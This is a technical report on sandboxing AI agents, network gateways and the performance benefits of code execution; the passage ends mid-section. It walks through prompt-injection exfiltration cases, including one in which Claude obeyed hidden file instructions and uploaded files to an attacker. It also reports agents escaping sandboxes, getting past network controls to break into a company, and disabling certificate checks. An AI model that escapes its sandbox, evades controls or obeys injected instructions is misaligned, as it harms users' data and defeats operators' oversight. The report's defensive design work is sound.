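# Sandboxed code execution for AI agents: effects on performance and safety, and the cost of restricting the network

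## What a sandboxed agent is, and the claims to be tested

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools and reads what they return, in a loop, until it has finished a task. Many agents can now also write and run programs on a computer with a command line, a Python interpreter and files. Engineers usually isolate this computer from everything around it and call it a sandbox. Sandboxing is older than language models. Cloud companies have long used it to run code they have no reason to trust, which includes code that a model has just written.

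### One question, two ways to answer it

An employee might ask an agent with access to the company's sales database which five customers brought in the most revenue last quarter. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a request, and other agents follow the same pattern. The agent software puts the question, standing instructions and a list of available tools into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either an answer or a request for a tool call, such as a database query. If the model requests a call, the software runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model answers without requesting another tool call.

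All of this has to fit into the context window, the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model can handle in one call, including its own answer. Bolin points out that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls for a single request and exhaust the window. A quarter's sales could easily run to thousands of rows, and if the database tool returns them directly, every row enters the prompt and the model has to find the top five by reading them.

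With a sandbox, the model can write a script to do the sorting. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, a guide for developers who build on Claude models, gives a nearly identical sales example. Claude writes a few lines of Python that query the database, sort the rows by revenue and print the first five. The script runs in a sandbox and pauses at the query until the developer's application fetches the rows and returns them to the script, which then resumes. Only the five printed entries reach the model. In this report, post-processing means running code on tool output to filter, join or compute before the model reads the result.

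The script in this example needs no internet connection. The developer's application talks to the database, and sorting rows is arithmetic. Suppose, though, that the employee goes on to ask which of the five customers were in the news this week. Now the agent has to fetch something that nobody has given it. People who praise agents with computers often run these two benefits together, computing on data already at hand and fetching things from the internet, but a rule that cuts the sandbox off from the internet stops the news search and leaves the sorting alone. (Mostly alone: the script might need a Python library that nobody has installed.)

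### How a sandbox isolates code

Sandboxes differ mainly in how they handle the kernel, the core of an operating system. A program can open a file, start another program or use the network only by sending the kernel a request called a system call.

The lightest sandbox is a restricted process. The agent's code runs as an ordinary program on the host, the machine running the sandbox, and the kernel blocks its access to certain files, system calls or connections. Seatbelt on macOS and Landlock on Linux work like this. A container gives the code its own view of files, processes and network, so that from inside it resembles a separate machine. In both cases the code still uses the host's kernel. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on server clusters, treats an ordinary container as too weak for agents that execute generated code, because a single flaw in the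 shared kernel could allow an escape. According to the documentation of gVisor, an open-source isolation tool, a tight filter for a restricted process has to list the system calls that one particular program needs, while a filter loose enough for most programs exposes most of the kernel. An agent constantly writes new programs, so whoever configures its sandbox will tend to choose the loose filter.

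A virtual machine has its own kernel. The host runs a hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines, and an attacker has to break through it to get out. A virtual machine needs memory set aside in advance and has to start a second operating system. MicroVMs reduce this overhead by running a minimal Linux kernel, and Amazon runs customers' code in them. gVisor is a middle option between a container and a virtual machine. It intercepts system calls from the code inside and handles them in its own reimplementation of Linux, so an attacker would need to defeat both gVisor and the host's kernel. Programs that make many system calls run more slowly under gVisor, and kernel features that its developers have not reimplemented are unavailable.

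Ranking these sandboxes from weak to strong does not fully compare them. In *SideKernel*, a study of sandboxes for coding agents on Apple computers, Prasakis (2026) ranks containers below microVMs but declines to place Seatbelt on the same scale without first specifying what the attacker can do. gVisor's *Security Model* similarly cautions that the host code that imitates a virtual machine's hardware can be more complex, and so more fragile, than a system call. Code in any of these sandboxes also shares the physical processor with other programs, so attackers may be able to infer secrets from the processor's behaviour.

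Companies choose the type of sandbox by product. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a gVisor container for code that Claude runs in the chat service, a restricted process for the coding agent Claude Code, and a full virtual machine for Claude Cowork, an assistant for office work. Often the sandbox surrounds only part of the agent. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies to Codex's own command-line tool. Tools that a user connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to outside services, have to supply their own safeguards. Even a perfect sandbox around the sales agent's sorting script would not limit its database tool, so the agent could still delete records if that tool allows it.

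Many people use agents without a sandbox. In an informal survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40 per cent of the 68 users of coding agents ran them in one. He recruited them largely through his own contacts and his university, and he treats the figure as anecdotal.

### What leaves the sandbox

Egress is network traffic that leaves a sandbox. A gateway is a service outside the sandbox through which all egress must pass; it allows or refuses requests and records them. It commonly uses an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations or operations, and refuses everything else.

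People usually want a sandbox because of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent will read. For example, a customer might use the comment field of an order to ask for the full customer list to be sent to an outside address. If the model reads that row, the request will be in the same prompt as the employee's question, and the model may act on it. Sending private data to someone who should not have it is called exfiltration, and an agent that reads sales records and has an open network connection can do it.

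Anthropic lists two sources of harm besides attackers: users who direct an agent to do something damaging, and models that take a harmful action nobody requested. It also reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task. Prasakis designs for a hostile agent with full control inside the sandbox, regardless of what made it hostile.

### The dog and the documents

Redpanda, a data-infrastructure company, briefly makes the case for combining a sandbox with a gateway in its 14 April post *OpenClaw is not for the enterprise* (2026). OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer and acts without waiting for a prompt. According to the security news site Krebs on Security (2026), it is most useful when it has complete access to its user's digital life.

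Redpanda opens with an objection from a commenter on the programming forum Hacker News, who wrote that putting OpenClaw in a sandbox is like giving a dog important documents and then, for fear that he might eat them, shutting him in a crate with them. The agent is useful because it can reach the calendar, e-mail and customer records, and enclosing these in the sandbox with the agent protects none of them. Sandbox builders agree. According to gVisor's documentation, an attacker who takes over a sandboxed program keeps access to whatever the sandbox's configuration allows.

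Redpanda proposes keeping the sandbox but storing credentials outside it, in a token vault. The agent reaches outside systems only through a gateway, so the company using it can record every tool call and shut off a misbehaving agent in one place. When the agent needs to act on a customer database, for example, the gateway gets a short-lived token from the vault that is valid only for that operation, and the agent never holds the token. (When a gateway adds a password or token to an outgoing request, this is called credential injection.) The sandbox should have only enough network access to reach the gateway.

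A short list of approved tools would be easier to police than a sandbox, but Redpanda favours sandboxes for performance. It argues that models draw insights from tool output much more efficiently when they can process it with standard Unix commands, and that sandboxes are the best way to allow this safely. Unix commands are small programs for tasks such as searching, sorting or counting text, and a user can chain them so that each works on the output of the last. Piskala (2026), in *From "Everything is a File" to "Files Are All You Need"*, argues more broadly that an agent that can write code and handle files needs fewer special-purpose tools, much as Unix replaced a separate interface for each device with a few common operations. His essay relies on historical analogy and practitioners' observations and includes no experiment.

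Redpanda offers no experiment either. It calls the performance benefit "well known" without citing a source. It also has a commercial interest in the argument, which is a reason to check it but does not refute it. Redpanda (2026) introduced an AI gateway in a press release of 18 February, two months before the post, and *Governing AI agents in production* (Redpanda, 2026) announced in June that a product with both a gateway and a token vault was generally available. In *Airlock*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), researchers at Imperial College London and Microsoft, also want network rules and credentials kept outside the agent's environment, so that an agent that has taken over its own machine cannot change the rules or read the credentials.

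Even if the design works as described, the reply answers only half of the objection. Redpanda concludes that a company with this architecture can stop worrying about the agent because the company no longer gives it sensitive material. That is true of credentials, but the sales rows still have to be in the sandbox for the agent to sort them with Unix commands, and such post-processing was the reason for having a sandbox. The design can limit how much data enters the sandbox and monitor what goes in and out, so much of its safety depends on the gateway.

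### Four claims

Redpanda's case contains four claims, and each could be true while the others are false.

1. Running code on tool output improves an agent's results.
2. A sandbox limits the damage an agent can do to its host.
3. A gateway limits the damage an agent can do to the outside world, and the data it can leak there.
4. Restricting the network in this way costs the agent little capability.

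Redpanda's phrase for the performance benefit, "more efficient", might mean more accurate answers, fewer tokens or less time, and an agent may improve on one of these without improving on the others. A fair test compares the same model on the same data with and without code execution. Internet access must also be the same in both cases, since an agent with an internet-connected computer may do better merely because it looked up the answer.

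The split between host and outside world follows Prasakis, who draws one boundary between the sandbox and its host and another between the sandbox and every other machine. The host boundary protects the user's computer from malware and deleted files. Piskala counts sandboxing among "well-understood problems", but Abdollahi and colleagues report that agents have already escaped from containers and virtual machines by exploiting bugs and faulty configurations. Both can be right if the principles are well understood but the installations are often poor. A company that relies on a sandbox still needs its own installation to be secure.

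The network boundary protects the data inside the sandbox and protects strangers from the agent. It can fail while the host boundary holds. Anthropic describes such a case in Claude Cowork. A file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key, and Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The virtual machine kept the host isolated throughout, but the gateway allowed the upload because Anthropic's service had to be on the allowlist for the product to work. Agents have also harmed strangers, most prominently in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got past their network controls and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

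Redpanda never argues for the fourth claim. It assumes that a gateway can mediate an agent's dealings with the world just as a limited set of tools would, and does not consider what the agent could have done with an open connection. An open connection would add almost nothing when the agent is sorting sales rows, but the news search depends on one entirely unless the gateway offers a search service. Much ordinary work falls between these cases. For example, a script may fail because a library is missing, or the explanation of an error message may be on a web page that the allowlist leaves out.

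## Why running code on tool output should help

Running code on tool output could improve performance, as Redpanda assumes, in several ways. A script can shorten what the model reads and do the model's arithmetic exactly. It can also search a file too long for the model to read, carry data from one tool to the next, and test an answer before the agent gives it.

### The cost of carrying a long response

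Kate, Rizk and colleagues (2025), in *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?*, collected responses from real web services. Responses listing a hotel's rooms averaged about 65,000 characters of JSON, a text format programs use to exchange labelled data. At roughly four characters per token, that is about 16,000 tokens. Every call resends the whole prompt, so the model processes the response again on each later turn, even if the task no longer needs it. If the agent takes ten more turns, the model processes the response 11 times, for a total of about 176,000 tokens.

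A model rereads all earlier tool responses after each new call, so the total number of tokens it reads grows quadratically with the number of calls. If each of *n* calls returns *r* tokens, the model reads the first response *n* times, the second *n* − 1 times and so on, for a total of *rn*(*n* + 1)/2. Ten responses of 16,000 tokens would fill 160,000 tokens of the context window by the end, and the model would have read 880,000 tokens in total. The context itself grows only in proportion to the number of calls, although Red Hat's *Code execution with MCP* (2026) describes it as growing quadratically.

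Suppose the user wants the cheapest room with free cancellation. If the agent software saves the response as a file, the model can write a Unix pipeline instead of reading it:

```
jq -r '.rooms[] | select(.free_cancellation) | [.price, .name] | @tsv' rooms.json | sort -n | head -n 1
```

The first program, jq, picks out the rooms with free cancellation and prints the price and name of each. The second sorts them by price, and the third keeps only the top line, which might be "118 Double room, courtyard view". The command and its result take up perhaps 100 tokens, so the same 11 readings add up to 1,100 tokens instead of 176,000.

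These figures leave out prompt caching, which changes the bill more than any other factor. The provider stores its processed version of the start of a prompt and reuses it when the next prompt starts the same way. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, storing text costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and rereading it costs a tenth of that price on most Claude models. The hotel response, stored once and reread ten times, then costs as much as 16,000 × (1.25 + 10 × 0.1) = 36,000 ordinary input tokens, about 80 per cent less than without caching. On Claude Opus 5, at $5 per million input tokens, the cost falls from 88 cents to 18. On Claude Fable 5.1, which has a steeper discount on rereading, the response costs as much as 24,000 ordinary input tokens. The pipeline is still far cheaper. Its command and result cost about as much as 600 ordinary input tokens, even with the tokens the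 model writes priced at five times those it reads.

The discount applies only while the cache lasts, and only to the start of the prompt that has stayed identical. By default the cache expires after five minutes without use, so an agent that waits longer for a slow job or a person's approval pays to store the whole prompt again. If a developer deletes the hotel response once the agent has finished with it, the prompt changes from that point on, and the provider has to process everything after it again.

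Caching also shortens the wait. Anthropic's *Prompt caching with Claude*, which dates from an earlier generation of models, reports that caching cut the delay before the first word of an answer to a 100,000-token prompt from 11.5 seconds to 2.4. But caching doesn't free any space in the context window or change what the model writes, so it wouldn't stop a model from picking the wrong room.

### Letting an interpreter calculate

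A model that works directly from tool output has to do any calculations correctly as well as read the text. Researchers began using an interpreter, the program that runs Python code, for this work well before sandboxed agents became common. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) and, shortly afterwards, *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) had models answer mathematical questions by writing a short program, which an interpreter then ran. Both papers compared this with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning and does the calculation itself.

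Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical model that gets each addition right 90 per cent of the time. It would get fifty in a row right with a probability of 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about half of one per cent. Current models add much more reliably. At 99.9 per cent, fifty additions would all come out right 95 per cent of the time, but 5,000 additions, one for each row of a sales table, would all come out right less than 1 per cent of the time. An interpreter does all 5,000 correctly if the program is correct.

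Gao and colleagues tested this by replacing one number in each of a set of school maths problems with a random integer of up to seven digits. With chain-of-thought prompting, the share that Codex (here an OpenAI model of 2022, not the later coding agent) solved fell from 65.6 to 23.1 per cent. When the model wrote code and an interpreter ran it, the share fell only from 72.0 to 61.2 per cent. In 16 of 25 cases that the researchers examined, the model wrote nearly the same explanation for both versions of the problem, so the larger numbers had mostly not confused its reasoning. They also had the model write Python and work out the result itself, without an interpreter. It solved only 23.2 per cent of the original problems that way, so running the code mattered far more than writing it.

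The same experiments included counting tasks, such as finding how many items in a list of household objects were vegetables. Chain-of-thought prompting solved 73.0 per cent of these tasks, and writing code solved 96.7 per cent. When using code, the model still had to identify the vegetables, but it put them and their quantities into a Python dictionary, and the interpreter added up the quantities.

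Better models have narrowed the gap on easy problems. When Chen and colleagues repeated their comparison with GPT-4, code raised the score from 92.0 to 97.2 per cent on school maths, and from 58.2 to 74.0 per cent on questions about company finances, where the figures can run to millions. Both results are years old, so they are weak evidence of how much today's best models gain. But the reason for the gain has not changed, and it matters more as tables get longer.

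### Searching, chaining and testing

A 400-megabyte server log would be about 100 million tokens, far too many for an ordinary context window, but a script can still search it. An example in Anthropic's documentation fetches a log, keeps the lines that contain the word "ERROR", and prints the number of matches and the last ten. If those ten lines mention a database, the model can then search the log for its name and print the lines around each match. The log stays in the sandbox, so a poor first search takes up little of the context window. Piskala describes coding agents that alternate between searching and reading in this way, but cautions that formats other than plain text must be converted first and that very large collections need an index.

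Code can also pass data from one tool to another without the model reading or copying it. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to take a meeting transcript from Google Drive and attach it to a customer's record in Salesforce, a sales database. With ordinary tool calls, the model reads the transcript in the first tool's output and then writes it out again as input to the second. For a two-hour meeting, this could add 50,000 tokens, and the model may make mistakes in copying. A script can store the transcript in a variable and pass it directly to the second tool.

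Loops save model calls in the same way. To check the expenses of 20 employees, an agent that calls its tools directly might need 20 model calls and would collect thousands of expense lines in its prompt. A single script can make all 20 lookups and print only the names of those who overspent.

*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this ability to combine calls improves results. In its method, CodeAct, the model writes every action as Python code and reads the output or error message before it acts again. The paper compared CodeAct with two common alternatives on 17 models. In both alternatives, the model requests one tool call at a time, either as JSON or as text in a fixed format.

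Wang and colleagues' first experiment used tasks that needed only one tool call, so loops and variables could not help. Code was the best format for 8 of the 17 models. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 got 76.7 per cent of tasks right with code and 82.7 per cent with JSON. Wang and colleagues suspect that developers had trained closed models specifically on JSON calls.

The second experiment used 82 tasks that typically needed several calls to several tools. The same version of GPT-4 solved 74.4 per cent of them with code, 53.7 per cent with text and 52.4 per cent with JSON. It averaged 5.5 turns with code and more than 7.5 with either text or JSON. Since the same model had done worse with code on single calls, its gain here probably came from combining calls rather than from greater familiarity with Python.

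Wang and colleagues report that code had the highest success rate for 12 of the 17 models, but two of these were ties, one of them at zero. Six of the eight open models solved fewer than 5 per cent of the tasks in any format, and with 82 tasks, one more success raises a score by 1.2 percentage points. Wang and colleagues also stopped every run after ten turns. A format that needs a turn for each call will reach that limit more often, so the limit may account for part of the difference in accuracy. The pattern is clearer among the closed models, where code did best for seven of nine, often by a wide margin.

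Finally, code lets an agent check its work. When a Python script crashes, the interpreter prints the faulty line and the type of error, and the model can correct the script and run it again. Wang and colleagues show an agent repairing its data analysis this way, but their example is an illustration, not a measured comparison. An agent can also write a test. After adding up sales by region, for example, it can check that the regional totals add up to the company total. The test gives the model new information, which rereading its answer would not. But the test can miss an error that affects both figures. If the database query left out returned goods, both will be too high and will still match.

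### Three forms of code use

Developers let models run code in three main ways, which differ in what calls the tool and how much of the output the model reads.

| Form | What calls the tool | What the model reads | Main advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell in a sandbox | The agent software or a command | Whatever each command prints | The agent can explore files in steps and run tests |
| Python that parses a response | The agent software | Often the whole response, then the script's result | Exact filtering and arithmetic |
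| Code that calls the tools | The script | Only what the script prints | Loops over many calls and data passed between tools |

A shell is the most general option. For example, Anthropic's *Code execution tool* lets Claude run commands and view, create and edit files. The agent can save a response, look at its first few lines, try a search and then change its approach, though each step usually takes another model call.

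When the model only writes a parser for a tool response, it gains exactness but may not save any tokens, because the simplest way to show it the response's format is to put the response in the prompt. Kate and colleagues compared parsers that models wrote with and without seeing the full response, and the most accurate parsers came from models that saw it.

Code that calls the tools itself avoids this double reading. Anthropic calls this programmatic tool calling, the method in the earlier sales example. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, calls its version "code mode", and its documentation credits CodeAct as the inspiration. Varda and Pai explain in *Code Mode* that the agent software turns each connected tool into a function in the programming language TypeScript and gives the model one tool, which runs code. When the code calls a function, the software outside the sandbox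 makes the real request and adds the access token.

Cloudflare's sandbox has no internet connection, and neither does the container Red Hat recommends for its similar system. An agent can still chain calls to connected tools because the real requests come from outside the sandbox.

Varda and Pai also argue for code because models have been trained on code from millions of real projects but only on a contrived set of tool calls, though they report no figures to support this. Wang and colleagues' single-call experiment tests the idea fairly directly, and it found no general advantage for code among the closed models. Cloudflare's argument about copying data between calls is stronger because it holds however well a model has learned to make tool calls.

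Claims about savings from this third form often combine savings on tool definitions with savings on tool output. Every tool comes with a definition that explains its inputs, and an agent with dozens of tools may carry thousands of tokens of definitions in each prompt. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* describes a cut from 150,000 tokens to 2,000, but that saving comes from loading definitions only when needed. Red Hat reports that its system had 53 per cent less token overhead than direct calls on one task. Much of that saving also came from definitions, because the prompt was already about 15,000 tokens shorter on the first turn, before any tool had returned anything. A separate Red Hat test better isolates the saving on tool output. Three calls returned 5,984 characters, and the script passed 147 of them on to the model.

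### Where the argument predicts no gain

If the user wants one value from a short response, such as a hotel's check-in time, the model has nothing to compute and can read the value directly. A script has to name the field and may name the wrong one. Kate and colleagues found that most of their models answered such questions better without code.

Code may not save money here either. With caching and ten later turns, as in the hotel example, the pipeline costs less than reading the response only if the response is longer than about 280 tokens. If the agent needs an extra model call to inspect the format and the conversation is already 30,000 tokens long, the threshold rises to about 1,600 tokens. Starting a container also adds a delay. Anthropic says programmatic tool calling is a poor fit for small numbers of calls with small responses.

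Code also adds little when the task is to judge meaning. Suppose a shop wants to know which of its 300 latest reviews are complaints. One review reads, "Third crushed box this month. Wonderful." A search for "refund" or "disappointed" will miss it, and no list of keywords will catch every such remark. The model has to read the reviews, though a script can first remove dates, order numbers and other fields the model doesn't need. Similarly, when each tool call depends on the model's judgement of the previous result, a script can't skip the model calls between them.

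Unfamiliar data can produce wrong answers that look right. Kate and colleagues describe a response in which every price was a string beginning with "USD", which the formal description of the fields did not always reveal. The hotel pipeline would fail silently on such data. Its sorting step uses alphabetical order when lines don't start with a number, so it would put "USD 118" before "USD 95", and the agent would report the more expensive room as the cheapest. A Python script that tried to convert "USD 118" into a number would crash, which is better because the model would see the error and could fix the script. Printing the first few records before writing the code is an easy precaution, but it would miss a price in euros in record 40.

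The argument holds only if the model writes good code. Gao and colleagues found that an early OpenAI model with weak coding skills did worse with programs than with chain-of-thought prompting, while its stronger successors did better. In the multi-tool experiment of Wang and colleagues, Anthropic's small model Claude Instant solved 31.7 per cent of the tasks with JSON and only 20.7 per cent with code. Leading models passed this level long ago, but developers often choose small models for cheap, repetitive work. Red Hat saw Google's Gemini Flash write "list_events" for a tool named "list-events". Even Claude Opus, Anthropic's larger model, needed 15 tool calls in Red Hat's system, compared with 10 when it called the tools directly, partly because it had to look up their names and inputs first.

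The hardest failure to notice is a filter that drops something important. In Anthropic's log example, the script keeps lines containing "ERROR" and prints the last ten. If the trouble began with a line marked "WARNING", or with the first of 4,000 errors, the model never reads that line. A model that reads the whole log may also overlook it, but could notice something that nobody thought to search for. The script does print the total number of errors, so the model can tell that the ten lines are only a small part of them, but it has no reason to suspect that there was a warning. A count of the discarded lines by severity would reveal that.

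## What a network gateway can and cannot guarantee

Sorting sales rows doesn't require an internet connection, but few agents can do without one entirely. An agent whose software runs in the sandbox has to connect to its model's host, and it may also need documentation, software libraries or a customer database. As the engineer simedw explains in *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy*, an agent that can download a library over an open connection can also send a company's secrets to any server, but cutting the connection makes the agent less useful. A gateway is a compromise between an open connection and none.

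### One way out

simedw works at V7, an AI company, and explains how V7's gateway works. The obvious first attempt is a proxy, a program that forwards requests for other programs. Most software looks for a proxy's address in environment variables, which are settings that a program inherits when it starts. Setting them takes three lines, after which common download tools and the libraries of OpenAI and Anthropic send their traffic through the proxy.

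Programs can ignore proxy settings. A short script that opens its own connection bypasses the proxy, and agents often write short scripts. An agent may do this unintentionally by choosing a library that doesn't support proxies.

The network itself therefore has to block other routes. V7 gives each agent run its own virtual network, with a firewall that drops all traffic except to the gateway's address and port. A program that ignores the proxy settings gets no connection. V7 still sets the proxy variables, but only to help ordinary software find the gateway.

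NVIDIA's OpenShell is software for running agents in sandboxes. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, it switches off networking in a Docker container and leaves only a private channel to the program that checks requests. A virtual machine under OpenShell has no network device. On Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across many servers, OpenShell depends on the cluster's own network rules, and NVIDIA advises operators to verify that their cluster enforces them.

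### One request, step by step

Suppose a script in the sandbox requests customer 1042's record from an online service. At V7, the request arrives at the gateway with a short-lived token that identifies the run, because different runs can have different rules. The gateway checks the service's name against that run's allowlist.

The gateway then looks up the service's numeric address. Programs normally do this themselves by querying a name server, but V7's firewall blocks such queries for two reasons. Each query sends a message outside the sandbox, so an agent could use queries to leak data. And if the sandbox did the lookup, a permitted name could lead to a forbidden address, such as the internal one from which programs on Amazon's cloud can fetch temporary credentials. V7's gateway rejects names that lead to internal addresses and connects only to the address it has checked.

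A gateway can also apply rules to the request itself. A web request has a method, such as GET for reading or DELETE for deleting, and a path that specifies the item, such as `/customers/1042`. A firewall filters only by address and port, so it can allow or block the whole service but can't allow reading a record while blocking its deletion. A gateway can do this if it decrypts the traffic first. V7 uses mitmproxy, an open-source tool that decrypts each request, applies the rules and re-encrypts the request before sending it on. V7 can then allow agents to read public code repositories and stop them from writing to private ones.

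For this to work, programs in the sandbox have to accept the gateway's certificate in place of the real service's. Programming languages look for certificates in different places, and if V7 misses one, some program will report an error. Turning off certificate checks is a tempting fix, and simedw observes that agents are very good at finding such fixes. The insecure setting can then end up in code the agent is writing for someone else, even if it doesn't open a hole in the sandbox. Programs that accept only certificates their developers chose in advance may not work through such a gateway at all.

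OpenShell can also restrict which programs can make a request. A rule might let the version-control program git reach a code-hosting site but refuse the same connection to a Python script. OpenShell records a cryptographic fingerprint of each authorised program when it first runs, and refuses the connection if the file later changes.

If the request passes, the gateway adds the credentials. V7 puts placeholder keys in the sandbox because some software libraries crash at startup without a key, and the gateway replaces the placeholders with real keys in outgoing requests. OpenShell ties each placeholder to particular hosts, ports and paths. Overwriting keys would also have helped in the Claude Cowork case, where replacing the attacker's key with the company's own would have sent the files to the company's account instead of the attacker's.

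Keeping a password out of the sandbox stops an agent from leaking it but not from abusing it, because the gateway attaches the password to any request that the rules permit. Redpanda's claim that an agent "can't leak or abuse what it can't see" is therefore only half right. The possible harm depends on what the password unlocks. Redpanda says that many business systems, including Salesforce, accept only individual users' logins, so its token vault lets an agent act with a user's own permissions. An agent working for the head of sales could then do anything the head of sales can do, unless the token or the gateway's rules restrict it.

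Finally, the gateway records the request. OpenShell's operators can read the log of refused requests to find destinations they forgot to allow. Redpanda wants the record to also include the model's inputs, outputs and reasoning, so that a company can reconstruct, for example, why an agent approved a loan. Logging alone doesn't prevent any action, but without it the company may never learn what its agent did.

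A gateway can also cause an agent to hang. Claude Code sends some preliminary requests when it starts, and V7 found that the program could hang if the replies were not in the expected format. When a connection failed halfway through a model's answer, Anthropic's library waited indefinitely for the rest. V7 had to program its gateway to return a clear error in both cases.

### Web requests and named operations

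A network proxy works with addresses and web requests, so its rules have to express a permission such as "may update a customer record" in terms of methods and paths. This is easy when the service has a separate path for each kind of item. Services that use GraphQL, a query language for web services, commonly receive all operations at a single path, with the operation named in the request body. In that case, a rule about methods and paths can't tell a harmless query from a deletion. OpenShell can inspect GraphQL requests and MCP messages, and NVIDIA says it can allow a read while blocking a write through the same service.

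A tool gateway offers the agent a list of operations, such as "update this record", and makes the web request itself. Redpanda gives the agent a command-line program for this purpose, which the agent can use to find out which services are available, call them, and pass the results to Unix commands in the sandbox. Cloudflare's code mode, with its fixed set of functions, has a similar effect.

If an agent can use the network only through a fixed list of tools, any operation missing from the list is unavailable, whereas with a proxy the administrator has to consider every request that a path rule might let through. But someone has to build each tool, and a program that installs Python libraries expects an ordinary web connection, so an agent that installs its own software will probably need a proxy too. A tool can also be too broad. For example, a "send message" tool that accepts any recipient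 and any text permits nearly as much as an open connection.

### What the rules guarantee

A gateway that is the sandbox's only way out guarantees that every request reaching the outside world is one the rules permit. This doesn't depend on how well the model recognises attacks, and it holds even if an attacker controls the agent completely and can run any code in the sandbox.

Training a model to resist prompt injection makes a harmful attempt less likely, but an attacker can try again with different wording. Abdollahi and colleagues point out that neither training nor software that detects injected instructions offers a deterministic guarantee, so they design for an agent that may be malicious from the start. A gateway limits what a harmful attempt can achieve, though it doesn't make the attempt less likely.

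A gateway can guarantee limits on what an agent can do, but not that the agent acts for a legitimate purpose. If a rule lets the sales agent look up any customer, the agent can look up all 40,000 of them, whether it is compiling a report or passing the records to a thief. The gateway can cap the number of lookups, but a cap high enough for the report may also allow the theft. A series of requests may also be harmful even if each request looks harmless on its own.

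An agent that is only allowed to read web pages can still leak private data, because it can put that data in the requests it sends for those pages. NVIDIA therefore treats every permitted destination as a potential route for exfiltration. Read-only access is much safer when the attacker cannot see the requests that the destination receives.

Operators need to know what a set of rules permits as a whole, which is hard when several people have added to it. OpenShell includes a "policy prover" for this. According to NVIDIA, it uses formal logic either to prove that the permissions stay within a limit set by the operator or to find a specific action that exceeds the limit. The proof covers only permissions that the prover models. If a permitted service can forward documents by e-mail and the prover's model omits this, data can still leave even though the proof is correct.

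### One hidden instruction under three sets of rules

The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for a combination that lets attackers steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The theft requires all three, and with an open network the sales agent has them. It reads customer records and the comments customers write on their orders, and a script can upload files to any server.

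A gateway mainly limits where the agent can send data. It can't remove the private data, which the agent needs for its work. It can block unfamiliar websites and any instructions hidden in them, but it can't block instructions hidden in the order comments, because those arrive in the same table as the sales figures.

Suppose an employee asks the agent to find the five largest customers and mark them as key accounts in the customer-record service, which can also send e-mail. A comment on one order contains an instruction to send the full customer list to an outside address, and the model follows it. Whether the list reaches that address depends on the network rules.

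| What the agent tries | Open network | Destination allowlist | Per-operation rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the list to the attacker's server | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| E-mail the list through the customer-record service | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| Mark the wrong customer as a key account | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

On an open network, the upload takes one line of code. If the sandbox also contains the password for the customer-record service, the agent can send that too, and the attacker can log in later without the agent's help.

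A destination allowlist might contain the sales database, the customer-record service and the company that hosts the model. An upload to an attacker's server fails because that server isn't on the list. But the agent needs the customer-record service for its task, so the gateway supplies the login, and the allowlist permits everything the service can do, including sending e-mail.

Per-operation rules could let the agent read orders and set one field, the account type, to "standard" or "key". The gateway would then block the e-mail, and the field is too small to be a practical place for a customer list. A free-text notes field would be riskier, particularly if customers can read the notes when they log in. Under any of these rules, an attacker could still get the agent to mark the wrong customers, because the rules have to let it mark customers to do its job. Someone has to check the result,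 or at least be able to reverse it.

The trifecta describes data theft, so removing an agent's ability to send data out does not prevent other damage. The agent may still be able to delete all the records, for example.

### Where the guarantee can fail

The guarantee holds only if there is no other path out of the sandbox. An agent that escapes to the host can use the host's connection, so the network restrictions depend partly on the sandbox's isolation from the host. Even without an escape, programs on the same computer may be able to signal each other through the timing of their work, which no gateway can check.

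The gateway itself must also be secure. It decrypts and reads requests that an attacker may have written, and it holds the passwords, so a bug in its code could give the attacker everything it protects. In one of the 2026 incidents, a weak point was a package proxy, a gateway that fetches software libraries.

Even a gateway that works perfectly can't control what a permitted service does with the data it receives. E-mail and file-sharing services are designed to send data to other people, and a code-hosting site may publish whatever an agent uploads. Before adding a service to an allowlist, a company should check who else can read what the agent writes there.

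Finally, credentials should stay out of the sandbox, because an attacker who obtains a password can use it from another computer, where the gateway has no effect. V7's sandboxes do contain the token that identifies the run, and the agent can read it, but it expires relatively quickly.

Smaller gaps come from configuration:

- IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, can bypass firewall rules written only for the older system, so V7 turns it off in the sandbox.
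- Services on the host may accept connections from the sandbox unless a separate firewall rule blocks everything except the gateway's port.
- Some traffic passes through a gateway unread, and OpenShell by default refuses to add credentials to it.
- OpenShell's request rules only log violations until an operator switches them to blocking, which NVIDIA recommends after a trial period.
- A rule that accepts any program defeats OpenShell's check on the calling program, so operators should name the few programs that need the connection.
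- When an operator approves a new destination, it stays open for the life of the sandbox, and recreating the sandbox clears it.
- A service may accidentally repeat a password in its reply, a risk that Abdollahi and colleagues would reduce with credentials that are useless to anyone but their holder.

### Separating the supervisor from the agent

OpenShell's design has changed since NVIDIA's *OpenShell* blog introduced it in March 2026, and the change concerns the safety of the gateway itself. Confusingly, OpenShell's "gateway" manages the sandboxes and distributes the rules, while a "supervisor" checks each agent's traffic and adds the credentials.

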